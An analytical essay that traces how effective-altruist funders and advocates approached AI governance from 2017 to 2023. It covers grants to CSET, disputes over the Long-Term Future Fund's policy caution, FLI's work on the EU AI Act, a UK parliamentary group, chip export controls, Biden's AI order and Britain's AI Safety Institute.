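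This reasoning holds only if better-informed officials make better decisions for the world. That is usually a sensible bet, but it is less certain in national security. An official who learns how much AI could do for the armed forces may conclude that the country must develop those capabilities before its rivals. In 2017 Brundage warned that talking to governments about AI's advantages could encourage an arms race. Open Philanthropy treated arms races as a danger that CSET would help to reduce, and did not list them separately among the ways the grant might backfire. It may have been right, but this is a clear case of sign uncertainty in a grant it considered excellent.

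The 2020 post opened with a precedent for paying experts before a crisis. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations supported a group, including the physicist Ash Carter, that studied what might happen to the Soviet nuclear arsenal. Carter presented the findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, then stayed with their staff to draft a bill. Nunn recalled building a consensus among senators in three to four weeks. By 2013, the resulting programme had helped to dismantle or eliminate more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser used the story only to show how much technology governance can achieve, and said he was not comparing AI with loose nuclear weapons. The story does support funding experts early, but Carter's group had a definite problem and could help to write a law as soon as senators asked. An expert who could offer only a sound understanding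 of the uncertainties would probably have been less useful.

The later grants to CSET suggest that Open Philanthropy was satisfied. It added $8 million in January 2021 and in August recommended another $38,920,000 over three years, bringing its total to about $102 million. CSET announced the August increase as $42 million and put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million. By then it had over 50 full-time staff, and some former employees had gone to the National Security Council and Congress. Dewey Murdick, the original head of data science, had replaced Matheny as director. Open Philanthropy had originally considered Matheny very important to the centre, but had evidently decided that it could do well without him.

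### The Long-Term Future Fund

Applicants without Matheny's reputation had more trouble getting funded. The Long-Term Future Fund pools money from donors who care about the long-run future and makes much smaller grants than Open Philanthropy, many to individuals. In 2022 Sam Hilton, who had argued with Muehlhauser the year before about intermediate goals, complained publicly that the fund invited applications for policy work but rarely funded it, especially when the project was new.

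Hilton had gone through the fund's published reports and found one grant for influencing policy, made in 2019 for his own work with an existing British parliamentary group. The fund told him of at least one more that it had not written up. Without searching, he knew of five other applicants who had seemed competent and whom the fund had turned down: someone at an established think tank, three groups that wanted to start something like a think tank, and one that planned a mass campaign. One of the five later got money from a fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

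Hilton had also heard from applicants about the reasons they were given. The fund told some that their projects had serious downside risks, which it could not specify. It told others that an anonymous adviser had objected, or that a successful project might be hard to close if the managers changed their minds about it. A senior person at a leading EA organisation had told Hilton that EA funders generally avoided new longtermist policy projects unless very senior, trusted people were in charge, citing CSET as an example.

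Hilton admitted that this was circumstantial. He was also an interested party, since he had applied to the fund and worked in the field he thought it neglected. Five projects is a small number, and perhaps all of them would have done harm. But Asya Bergal, who ran the fund, confirmed his main point. She had a much higher bar for projects that involved contact with policymakers than for policy research, and she stood by it. The fund regularly supported research, including GovAI and people doing doctorates, but she could think of only three grants over the previous year that involved dealing with policymakers, two of them for new projects.

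Bergal was in effect using the distinction that Jade Leung had found missing from Flynn's post. Someone could get money fairly easily to compare licensing schemes, but less easily to discuss them with a minister's advisers.

#### Four risks and a reply

She gave four reasons for caution. A project might push harmful policies or make an important issue partisan. It might make people who care about the long-term future look unpleasant, unrealistic or incompetent to policymakers. Or it might take up the available space, so that better people who came later would have to work through it. A commenter with experience of several EA funders answered each reason and argued that funders overrated the risk of accidental harm.

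The commenter pointed out that harmful policies, like any others, are very hard to get adopted. Companies, officials, campaigners and politicians all have a say, and they stop many bad ideas, though they also often spoil good ones.

The commenter thought election campaigns carried a greater risk of partisanship than policy work. Flynn had run for Congress as a Democrat in 2022, with support from two of the party's largest donors. He lost in the primary, and longtermism did not become a partisan issue. This is encouraging but limited evidence, as the commenter recognised, because Republicans would have had much more reason to attack his views if he had reached the general election.

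The commenter expected incompetent people to make too little progress to do much damage through bad impressions. Longtermism's rich and well-known supporters would also affect its reputation more than one awkward applicant would. The commenter added that any new organisation risks taking up space, and that policymakers already deal with so many groups that one more makes little difference.

Bergal agreed that most grants were very unlikely to lead to harmful policies or partisanship, though she said both became more likely if a project was unusually successful. She was less persuaded about the other two risks. People who never change a law can still often get a meeting, and the official will remember the impression they made. She had also seen EA projects discourage others from working on the same problem. In her experience, the people discouraged were others who cared about the long term,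 and who thought someone else had the job covered or felt awkward about competing. This answers the commenter's point about crowded parliaments fairly well, since a single weak organisation can put off others in a field of only a few dozen people.

Her strongest argument was that she could not remember rejecting a policy project that seemed to have a huge upside. Many of the rejected applicants wanted to work on AI, and she did not think the field had very good concrete requests to make of policymakers. If that was true, even a small risk of harm could outweigh the likely gain. The lack of agreed goals that Muehlhauser had reported in 2021 was therefore affecting which organisations could start.

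Hilton replied that there were plenty of requests to make, citing a database of more than 250 policy proposals on existential risk and giving AI examples such as caution in military use. He was also surprised that the discussion had been about AI, because none of the applications he knew of had focused on it. He thought AI was about three times as likely to cause a catastrophe as engineered pandemics and unknown risks, but guessed that the others were about six times as easy to reduce through policy work in Britain, which would make such work twice as valuable outside AI. Uncertainty about whether to speed up or slow down AI is no reason to reject a project on pandemic preparedness. If his five examples were typical, the fund was applying its caution to many projects outside AI, where there was less reason for it.

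#### Who could say no

Hilton also attributed the disagreement to different ways of managing risk. Funders tried to limit it by choosing people they already trusted, with perhaps 20 years' experience, and by letting outside advisers object. Policy professionals looked more closely at the kind of project and its plan for avoiding mistakes. They also noticed that senior figures have political enemies, whereas a junior person may attract no attention.

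He worried particularly about vetoes. If five advisers each reject one proposal in five, for unrelated reasons, and any of them can stop a grant, only about a third of proposals (0.8 to the fifth power) will survive. This problem, the unilateralist's curse in reverse, is more likely when experts disagree about what is good, and Bergal said that policy people disagreed to a surprising extent.

Oliver Habryka, another manager of the fund, said it did not normally work this way. The fund usually made a grant if one manager was excited about it and the others had no strong reasons to stop it. The managers rarely asked more than one or two outside experts. He conceded that in policy and biosecurity an expert's negative opinion usually meant rejection, and that the fund might consult more experts about policy than about other subjects. With two advisers, 64% of the proposals in the example would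 survive, a much milder effect than Hilton feared.

Habryka thought he was probably the fund's most sceptical manager on policy. He doubted that there had been any real policy successes for the long-term future, and wanted applicants to explain how they would get past obstacles that others had failed to overcome. He was especially wary of plans to place smart people in government. He had seen such plans fail several times, and many people in policy had told him it was hard to think clearly inside government institutions. He also considered it somewhat uncooperative for a movement to seek power by getting its own people into office.

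Habryka's criticism applied to the route that Flynn and 80,000 Hours recommended. If government work gradually makes people worse at thinking about the problem, they may gain less career capital than it seems. But Habryka based this on conversations and his own observation, and other managers were more hopeful. One colleague said he had been the main evaluator for almost none of the policy applications.

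A commenter noticed that the four managers listed on the fund's website all had computer science degrees and no policy experience. The website was out of date and did not list a new manager who had worked in federal agencies, think tanks and campaigns. Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grants at the much larger funder, broadly disagreed with Hilton and agreed with Bergal about the risks.

### Caution, staff time and secrecy

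Open Philanthropy made few policy grants before 2020, and Muehlhauser gave reasons other than its doubts. He said annual spending depended on how much staff time the funder could give to the area and which opportunities it happened to find. The grant pages support him on staff time, since they show that he investigated at least seven of the 14 top-group grants in 2020, as well as the CSET grant. A funder with one or two people on a subject can make a few large grants or a number of small ones, but it can't easily start a new field.

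In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave GovAI $2,537,600 to do research and train newcomers. In 2022 it gave $2,023,322 to the Wilson Center to teach congressional staff about AI and about $5.1 million to the Center for New American Security for AI policy work. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — AI Standards* records another $300,000, from July 2021, for developing and implementing AI safety standards. These four grants came to about $10 million, more than all the top-group grants from 2016 to 2020 apart from CSET's. Yet in July 2021 Muehlhauser reported very little consensus on which goals were good. Spending grew while the uncertainty remained, so a shortage of staff or of organisations ready to use the money had probably also limited earlier spending.

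Doubts about goals explain the kinds of project Open Philanthropy funded better than a shortage of staff does. It was willing to spend a hundred million dollars on a think tank while also paying for seminars and training, but it spent very little on getting governments to adopt specific measures. More staff would have allowed it to make more grants, but would not by themselves have made it surer which laws to support. The work on safety standards is a partial exception, and it fits the goal of high assurance, which Muehlhauser already trusted.

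The evidence on rejected applicants is much thinner. Neither side in the 2022 dispute said how many policy projects had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, so outsiders can't compare its acceptance rates for policy and technical research. Published grants are also a poor guide. Habryka said that nearly all policy applicants asked the fund not to write about them publicly, and that it often sent the good ones to private donors. He knew of at least $20 million for policy projects on top of CSET's grant. Hilton was right that the public record contained little policy work, but some grants may have been secret.

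Hilton believed that talented people were not starting policy organisations in 2021 because they had heard there was no money for them. Grants made without an announcement would not have corrected that impression. Funders could then have received fewer good applications and concluded that there was little worth funding. Hilton had no figures on how often this happened, but stricter funding standards can discourage people who would have met them.

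In their more recent account of Open Philanthropy's early years, Berger and Oehlsen write that AI safety was so new that there were few obvious ways to improve the outcome. They quote Muehlhauser's questions about regulation and the speed of progress, and say this uncertainty led Open Philanthropy to support academic research, new institutions and the training of experts. They don't mention the limits on staff time that Muehlhauser had described in 2020. They are also pleased that many grantees disagreed about the risks and what to do about them, and Open Philanthropy gave those grantees a lot of freedom in their approach. They still describe substantial uncertainty about the effects of policy, but the work they now consider valuable includes proposals to make large AI developers adopt safety practices, such as California's SB 53.

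## Groups that approached governments without waiting, 2017 to 2022

While researchers and funders held back, some people with similar concerns went to governments anyway. Their experience helps test whether policy projects led to the four harms Asya Bergal feared: bad policy, partisanship, a poor reputation, and crowding out better people. It is also relevant to klevanoff's warning that others would write the rules if careful people kept quiet.

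### Weapons and principles

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the charity that received Open Philanthropy's first AI governance grant, started earliest. In January 2017 it brought AI researchers and others together at Asilomar in California, where they agreed on 23 principles for developing AI. FLI then promoted the principles to legislators, and in 2018 California's legislature endorsed them in a nonbinding resolution.

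Several of the principles resemble the recommendations that Flynn already considered safe. They call for funding research on beneficial AI, avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons, and developing superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. FLI's success with them is therefore weak evidence about how riskier proposals would fare.

FLI's campaign against lethal autonomous weapons was riskier by the standards of Flynn and Brundage, who were both unsure whether opposing such weapons would do good. FLI went ahead anyway, releasing a short film about killer drones in 2017 and a pledge for researchers and companies in 2018. By the end of 2022, governments had discussed the weapons at the United Nations for years without agreeing on a treaty. This meant that no bad policy had been locked in, but it was still unclear whether a ban would have helped.

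FLI does not seem to have lost access because of the campaign. It still names regulating these weapons as one of its two priorities in Europe in the description that accompanies Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter*. It also says it works closely with leading AI developers on its policy positions and has championed the UN Secretary-General's recommendations on AI alongside the French and Finnish governments. Organisations describe themselves favourably, but FLI could hardly have listed these partners if officials and researchers had dismissed it.

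### A parliamentary group in London

Cambridge students set up the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations in October 2017, within weeks of Flynn's post. All-party parliamentary groups are groups of British MPs and peers who meet to discuss a subject. Parliament recognises them but gives them no powers or money, so charities or companies often pay for their staff. From March 2019, Sam Hilton, who later complained about the Long-Term Future Fund, ran the group with Caroline Baylon, who had worked in defence and think tanks.

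*APPG for Future Generations Impact report* (Brian and Hilton, 2021) puts the group's costs for the 13 months to June 2021 at £63,500, which paid for about 1.7 full-time staff. Over a little more than two years, the group's membership grew from 23 parliamentarians to 108, including 38 from Labour, 29 Conservatives and 19 crossbench peers.

The group mostly asked for better institutions. It wanted the government to assess extreme risks properly and supported a Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill led by the crossbench peer John Bird. According to Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2021), the bill would have made public bodies publish assessments of how their decisions affect future generations, and would have set up a national commission. None of this required a view on whether AI should advance faster or slower, so the group avoided the questions on which Muehlhauser's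 veterans disagreed.

Brian and Hilton claimed credit for two policy changes that year. In March 2021 the government promised to review its approach to risk assessment, a few months after Hilton wrote a paper recommending this. The Scottish National Party also adopted a policy on future generations after the group helped one of the party's MPs draft a resolution. The year before, the group had helped bring about a House of Lords committee on risk. Brian and Hilton calculated that the group was achieving about one major policy success for every £35,000 spent.

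Hilton went back to these claims in December 2025. Posting as weeatquince (2025), in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, he revised most of the scores downwards:

| Policy change and date of estimate | Importance | Group's share of outside work | Chance it would not have happened without the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of risk assessment (2021) | High | 85% | 67% |
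| Review and Lords committee together (2025) | Medium, tentatively | 50% | 67% |
| Scottish policy (2021) | Medium | 95% | 95% |
| Scottish policy (2025) | Low | 45% | 95% |

The British government had improved its risk assessment, which was now more detailed, relied less on misleading worst-case scenarios, and covered some risks over five years instead of two. The public risk register still left out AI, although the government was funding AI safety research. The rules on spending for long-term resilience had not changed. Scotland still had no commissioner for future generations, and Hilton thought it somewhat unlikely to get one.

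The 67% figure also deserves some suspicion. Before writing his paper, Hilton would have put the chance of a review happening anyway at less than 10%. He raised this to a third because the government agreed so easily that officials might already have planned what he recommended. He advised others to seek changes that governments would readily accept, which is sensible, but those changes are also the most likely to happen without help.

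Outside evaluators were positive about the group. Founders Pledge's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations* credits it with "a concrete preliminary impact on UK policymaking". Giving What We Can's *APPG for Future Generations* explains that the organisation used to recommend the group because of that evaluation, so its endorsement was not independent. Neither endorsement replaces the later review, which shows that a promising commitment can shrink considerably in five years.

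#### The critics of the bill

In March 2022 two forum members argued that the bill could do the sort of damage that funders feared. In *Concerns with the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill*, Larks and John_Myers (2022) supported its aims but thought its wording dangerously vague. Public bodies would have to meet present needs "without compromising" the ability of future generations to meet theirs. Read literally, this might forbid a project that gave everyone large benefits but did slight harm to the future. The bill also defined preventative spending so broadly that it could cover almost anything a government buys.

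They blamed a similar law, passed in Wales in 2015, for the cancellation of a road whose projected benefits were 2.2 times its costs, and then for a halt to all road investment. They also pointed out that the British bill's operative clauses never mentioned existential risk. They wrote that the governing party opposed the bill, and that endorsing it without much discussion could make effective altruists look naive to experienced officials.

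These are good objections to the text, but the bill did not become law. Private members' bills rarely do, as Brian and Hilton had pointed out, and serve mainly as campaigning devices. The charge of partisanship is only partly right, because the group had helped redraft the bill to appeal to Conservatives, and a Conservative MP, Simon Fell, introduced a version in the Commons. Larks and John_Myers were uncertain how much effective altruists had shaped the drafting.

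Evidence about the movement's reputation is mixed. Larks and John_Myers knew people in government who found it naive about what policies would achieve in practice. But the Deputy National Security Adviser wrote to thank Hilton for contributing to the government's review of security and foreign policy. Both accounts could be true, since Hilton's paper on risk management was more careful than the bill.

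The group does not appear to have crowded anyone out. Hilton had worried that its gains would fade once he stopped working on them, but found that other organisations, such as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, had taken over the follow-up. A commenter from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk said in 2021 that the group's advice and contacts were very helpful to researchers there.

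The group did have problems that Bergal had not listed. When Baylon took over most of the work in 2022, it turned towards defence, Ukraine and scenario planning, and Hilton later thought that effective altruist funders might for a time have been paying for work that did not closely match their interests. By 2024 Baylon was running the group alone. She had to stop because of a family emergency, and the group lost its registration that March and did not hold events again until November 2025. Hilton also thought that narrower requests about specific risks might have achieved more. The general requests had been fairly safe but had changed less than he hoped.

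### General-purpose AI in European law

FLI's work on the European Union's AI Act is a better test of the advice to wait, because FLI sought binding rules on the technology itself. In April 2021, the European Commission published a draft that regulated AI mainly by its use, with strict duties for uses such as screening job applicants. This left a gap for general-purpose AI, such as large language models, which are not built for any one use. As Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* explains, the draft effectively exempted their developers from several requirements.

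The Future of Life Institute (FLI) responded quickly, and dates its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) to 4 August of that year. Its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) covers ten subjects, starting with general-purpose systems. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute's paper on GPAI* (2022) summarises FLI's argument that the Act should cover these systems by default, because software can spread into new areas much faster than the EU can pass new laws. FLI also argued that the systems' creators should share responsibility for safety with the European companies that use them.

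That second request gave European businesses a reason to agree, since otherwise a small firm in Lyon might be held responsible for faults in a model built in California. The Future of Life Institute also cited a warning from ALLAI, a responsible-AI organisation, that leaving these systems out could stifle innovation. Its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) describes how the subject had entered the negotiations. Slovenia, which held the presidency of the Council of the EU in late 2021, had added an article on general-purpose systems, and member states and parliamentary committees were suggesting changes.

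#### What the Act requires

The EU adopted the Act in 2024 with a separate set of rules for general-purpose models. Every developer must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

Developers of the most capable models have further duties because these models may pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk if training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. They can show compliance by following a code of practice published in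 July 2025.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Under the timetable in the Act as adopted, the Commission could enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In late 2026, the power to fine developers is only a few months old, so it is too early to tell how much the rules improve safety.

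FLI got most of what it had asked for, but it was far from alone in asking. Amba Kak, Timnit Gebru and other experts, many of them better known for work on present-day harms, asked for the same inclusion, backed by 57 signatories. FLI also had to defend the provisions late in the negotiations against pressure to exempt foundation models, the large models on which other products are built. In *Protect the EU AI Act*, it called voluntary codes "weak substitutes for mandatory regulation". Nobody has calculated FLI's share of the credit, and Hilton's revisions give reason to distrust any high figure. But FLI had clearly worked on the problem for over a year before ChatGPT made general-purpose AI famous.

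#### The political price

Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, believes early advocacy did too much political damage. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), he accepts that including general-purpose AI in the Act was valuable. But safety advocates ended up defending the whole bill to stop it from failing, along with concessions to other groups that industry and right-wing parties disliked. He thinks this used up goodwill, tied AI safety to an unpopular law, and left the French government determined to interfere with safety efforts.

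Leicht also argues that early rules are generally unpopular because companies feel the paperwork immediately, while the benefit is avoiding a future accident. Advocates have to describe vivid dangers to win support, and if those dangers don't appear soon, officials may disbelieve later, better-founded warnings. He would have concentrated on building expert public institutions and saved more of the political fight until the risks were easier to see. He concedes that this is less persuasive if AI's dangers arrive suddenly, without smaller accidents as warnings, so Garfinkel's question about development scenarios still matters to the dispute.

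This is the best evidence in these cases that one of the feared harms appeared, though Leicht offers a political judgement, not measurements. Some of the opposition would have formed anyway, since companies rarely welcome new duties. More importantly, FLI did not choose the date. The Commission had proposed the bill in 2021, and if FLI had stayed silent, it would have left the bill's gap for others to deal with. Advocates who wanted to wait for clearer risks would have had to hope that the EU would reopen a major law a few years after passing it. This was possible, as the Commission showed in November 2025 when it proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses. But that proposal would loosen the timetable, and campaigning to add new duties for developers would probably have been harder.

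The Act may still do harm if, as Muehlhauser feared, it favours less careful developers elsewhere, and there is not yet enough evidence to tell whether it will.

### Flynn's run for Congress

In 2022 Flynn entered the Democratic primary for a new congressional district in Oregon. Running for office was consistent with his 2017 advice to seek influential positions. He campaigned largely on preventing pandemics and said little about AI, so the campaign is better evidence about the risks of seeking office than about the risks of proposing AI policy.

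Most of the money came from outside. NPR's Grisales described a bitter contest with nine candidates, more than $18 million in spending and a complaint to the Federal Election Commission. Michigan Public's *Bitter feuds and crypto ties* (2022) reports that a 30-year-old cryptocurrency billionaire and the Democratic leadership in Congress backed groups that supported Flynn. The billionaire was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. Flynn came second with 13,052 votes to Andrea Salinas's 26,101, according to the EA Forum's *Carrick Flynn*. Bankman-Fried's political action committee alone spent over $10 million supporting Flynn, or more than $750 for each vote he received.

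The day after the vote, Daniel_Eth (2022) argued in *Some potential lessons from Carrick’s Congressional bid* that the feared damage to effective altruism had not occurred. Flynn would have been an easy target because he was a vegan who had worked mostly on helping people abroad and had published with Bostrom on superintelligent AI. His opponents instead attacked his links to cryptocurrency, his recent return to Oregon, and his record of voting in only two of the previous 30 elections. Two major articles about the movement's part in the race were mostly positive.

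Carol Greenough, a Democratic organiser in the district, replied that voters still knew little about Flynn despite his constant advertising. She had found fewer than ten contributions to him from Oregonians outside his family, compared with more than 750 for Salinas. Late in the race, Bankman-Fried's committee spent almost $1 million attacking Salinas. Another commenter checked an advertisement that called her a drug company lobbyist. He could trace the claim only to one of her 11 lobbying clients in 2014, a company that later gave her campaign $250, and he concluded that the advertisement was very misleading. Salinas won the primary, so effective altruists did not gain the ally in Congress they had sought, and their largest political donor had paid for attacks on the winner.

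The campaign also affected discussion inside the movement. Michael Chen, who gave the maximum donation and called voters, had noticed the hostile press and the shortage of local donors. He kept his concerns to himself until after the vote, partly because he feared hurting Flynn's chances. A commenter on *The best $5,800 I’ve ever donated to pandemic prevention* thought that posts asking for support substantially harmed the quality of debate. Because the movement relies on open criticism to decide where money should go, this may have done it more harm than the bad press in Oregon.

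The commenter in the funding dispute who took the race as a sign that longtermism would not become partisan was relying on an easy issue, pandemic prevention, which few voters oppose. Congressional races were not yet being fought over AI. By May 2026, AI companies were among the groups spending record sums to defeat candidates they disliked, according to Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026). A candidate who proposed regulating AI at that point would face opponents that Flynn did not.

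Daniel_Eth also judged the effect on reputation too early. FTX went bankrupt six months later, and prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried with fraud. His connection with effective altruism then did far more reputational damage than anything said in the primary. That damage had nothing to do with Flynn's policies, and a funder worried about careless policy proposals would not have predicted it.

### How much these cases can show

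None of these efforts produced a disastrous law, but several produced no law. Even if none had done any harm, that would have been weak evidence that the approach was safe. Open Philanthropy's example of a risky grant had a 20% chance of causing harm. Four independent projects with that risk would all avoid harm 41% of the time (0.8 to the fourth power), so a funder could see no harm from four projects and still be right to worry.

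The people behind these efforts were also unusual. The unilateralist's curse suggests that they overrated their plans, which would make their record worse than a typical project's, but they may have been better connected and more skilled than people who stayed out. The parliamentary group had met the funders' own standards. EA Forum's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations* records over $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, which includes the Long-Term Future Fund, and over $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022. The group's record can't show what would have happened if funders had accepted the applicants they turned away.

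Only FLI's campaigns on weapons and on the AI Act clearly went beyond what Flynn had thought safe to propose, and only the work on the Act led to binding rules. That work supports klevanoff's point that a legislature may act before researchers are ready, and Leicht's point that joining in has political drawbacks. A fairer test would be to list the policy projects that sought money in these years, including the rejected ones, and check on each five years later. Hilton, who did this kind of follow-up for his own group, thinks policy organisations should do it routinely and funders should demand better reporting of results.

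## Who was ready when governments turned to AI, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Eleven months later, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and the same week the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and launched an AI Safety Institute. This was the narrow window that Flynn had warned about in 2017. His plan needed skilled people in influential posts by then, and strategy researchers who could tell them what to push for. A fair number of people had reached such posts, but the researchers agreed on little about what those people should push for.

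### The chip controls of October 2022

The American measure with the clearest link to CSET predated ChatGPT. On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting China's access to advanced computing chips (*The United States Announces Export Controls*, 2023). Exporters needed licences to sell China the chips, related software and much of the equipment for making them. According to CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls*, some Americans also needed permission to help develop chips there. Palmer wrote in the New York Times that the 139-page rule amounted to a declaration of economic war, issued by a bureau with about 350 agents and officers.

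Training a leading AI model takes thousands of these chips, and only a few companies can make them or the machines that print them. CSET had studied this supply chain closely, and in 2020 Flynn and CSET's Saif Khan published a Brookings paper arguing that democracies should restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to keep China dependent on democracies for advanced chips. Within three years of advising most people to hold back, Flynn had made a fairly specific proposal. It relied on facts about factories and suppliers, which he could establish without knowing whether AI would improve gradually or in one jump.

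People from CSET also worked in the White House. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held senior posts there from March 2021 to June 2022. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), which draws on government records, Matheny brought in Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's project on AI and cyber security, under a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university every month. The news site Semafor called Buchanan one of the key architects of the chip controls. Buchanan told the Examiner that he followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

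It is harder to say what would have happened without CSET, but some tightening of chip export controls would probably have come anyway. Three weeks before the rule, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that America could no longer be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in such technologies and had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" (quoted in ChinaTalk). The Trump administration had already pressed the Dutch government to stop exports of the most advanced chipmaking machines. CSET's research and former staff more plausibly affected how well officials chose what to restrict.

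The episode is an ambiguous test of Flynn's plan. People in the right offices acted and had usable research, but their direction came from Sullivan's view of competition with China, not from any agreement among strategists about how to make advanced AI safe. Flynn had considered avoiding an arms race one of the few safe things to recommend, and some effective altruists think the controls encouraged one. One EA Forum commenter argued that somebody trying to prevent an arms race could hardly have chosen a worse policy. Others answer that the United States can't oversee how companies use advanced chips if China can make or buy its own.

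The dispute has continued. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* replies to a critic, Zilan, who holds that the controls are not a safety measure and that Americans who treat them as one make it harder to work with Chinese colleagues on safety. The article accepts that this damage occurs but attributes it to researchers who misunderstand the controls and to the mix of people who support them. This is another case of sign uncertainty, here about a policy already in force.

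Later rules widened the controls in 2023 and 2024. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares them with CoCom, the system through which America and its allies limited sales to the Soviet bloc. CoCom's list of restricted goods kept growing, which weakened enforcement, and the Soviet Union got key technologies anyway. The article describes the present system as similarly porous. In May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded a later, broader rule that would have set limits for most of the world. The Examiner writes that it rescinded the earlier rule on chip exports, but the controls on China remain in force in late 2026. The administration has, however, allowed sales of some chips that they used to block.

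### The executive order of October 2023

Section 4 of Biden's order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop safety standards. The order also required developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to tell the government about the training and the results of their safety tests. That threshold was ten times the one in the EU's AI Act.

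By then Buchanan was the White House's special adviser on AI, and Matheny was running the RAND Corporation, a large think tank that does much of its work for the government. In a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, collected evidence of RAND's role in the order. He cited Politico's report that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were especially involved in section 4. He added that the order contained all six recommendations that RAND's Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. A RAND spokesman described its contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. According to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), he also said that RAND exists to do research and share it.

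RAND clearly helped to draft Biden's order, although outsiders cannot say which sentences it wrote. Days before Biden signed the order, Matheny himself said that RAND had helped. Cruz's letter is weaker evidence, because he was hostile and spent much of it accusing the administration of censorship, and several of the six ideas were already circulating widely by 2023.

Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to spend at Matheny's discretion, citing his record at CSET and in the White House. He used it for a research fund and a training programme in technology policy. Open Philanthropy later gave another $10.5 million, also to be spent at his discretion. RAND said the money had no bearing on its recommendations.

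Of these measures, this one came closest to what Flynn had in mind. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in the Biden White House, knew the officials there, and could supply text when they wanted it. On 19 April, just twenty weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several people at another policy network, saying he had already shown it to about 40 congressional staffers from both parties.

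But Flynn had expected strategists to settle the direction first, and they hadn't. Muehlhauser's list that month included licences, but he warned that any item on it might be harmful. In June, Jack Clark, by then at the AI company Anthropic, opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". The people in place went ahead despite much the same uncertainty that the 2017 advice had given as a reason to hold back.

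Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, in January 2025. A RAND paper had warned in April 2024 that a new president might do this, and had urged Congress to consider something more permanent. The institute that NIST set up to test models survived under a new name. Most of Biden's leading AI advisers went to universities and think tanks, and some to AI companies, according to Pirate Wires. In the earlier toy model, this was a policy with a high *s*. A president could repeal it with a signature, so it was unlikely to lock in either a mistake or anything good.

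### Britain's AI Safety Institute

The British government moved faster and relied less on people already in government. In April 2023 it announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI, modelled on the taskforce that had bought Covid vaccines. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired it. Jade Leung, who had spotted the missing step in Flynn's scheme in 2017, joined from OpenAI that autumn and later became chief technology officer of the institute that grew out of the taskforce.

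Politico wrote that October that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "now largely dominate" Britain's work on regulating advanced AI. Politico did not say how many there were, and the institute's job was to test models, not regulate them. But people from the small field of 2017 did hold important jobs there.

Leung's career still fits the plan poorly, because she had gone from research at Oxford to an AI company without spending years rising through the civil service. A government in a hurry could hire someone like her directly because it needed people who understood the models. That suggests technical expertise and a good reputation were at least as useful in 2023 as a government job taken in 2018. Britain could do this because it was building a new body. An outsider would have found it much harder to join the Commerce Department and rewrite its export rules.

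The government renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and it still tests leading models. It has outlasted the American order, which also dates from the autumn of 2023.

### People start asking for the proposals

Before ChatGPT came out, Matthew Yglesias, a widely read policy columnist, had already noticed the lack of proposals. In *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea*, published in September 2022, Yglesias (2022) complained that the answer on AI risk had long been "worry more". He had just spent several days talking to people at an EA conference in Washington and had found nobody with a really convincing plan for regulation.

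Yglesias's own suggestion started with the Dutch company ASML, the only supplier of the most advanced chipmaking machines. Governments could require it to sell only to chipmakers that accepted certain rules. He left the rules open but mentioned a remote off switch in AI chips and a limit on how many could work together. He also wanted competition authorities to say that AI companies could legally cooperate on safety. He thought the costs would be low, mainly some lost business for ASML and slightly more expensive AI. Nobody he spoke to was very optimistic about any of it. In another column, he wrote that he had offered to write about AI policy if people closer to the work had ideas for him, but they mostly didn't.

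The Commerce Department published the chip rule nine days after his article on ASML. The rule used the same point of leverage, but to hold back China rather than to impose safety rules on everyone, so his complaint about safety rules still stood.

A year later Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, gave a talk at an EA conference in Berlin on the field's errors in AI governance. One error he listed was the lack of concrete policy proposals. He guessed that people had expected AI to take off suddenly and politics to carry on as usual until it did. A commenter on the EA Forum broadly agreed, but remembered plenty of people who had worked on policy details or called for more of that work. The commenter thought this work had received too little attention.

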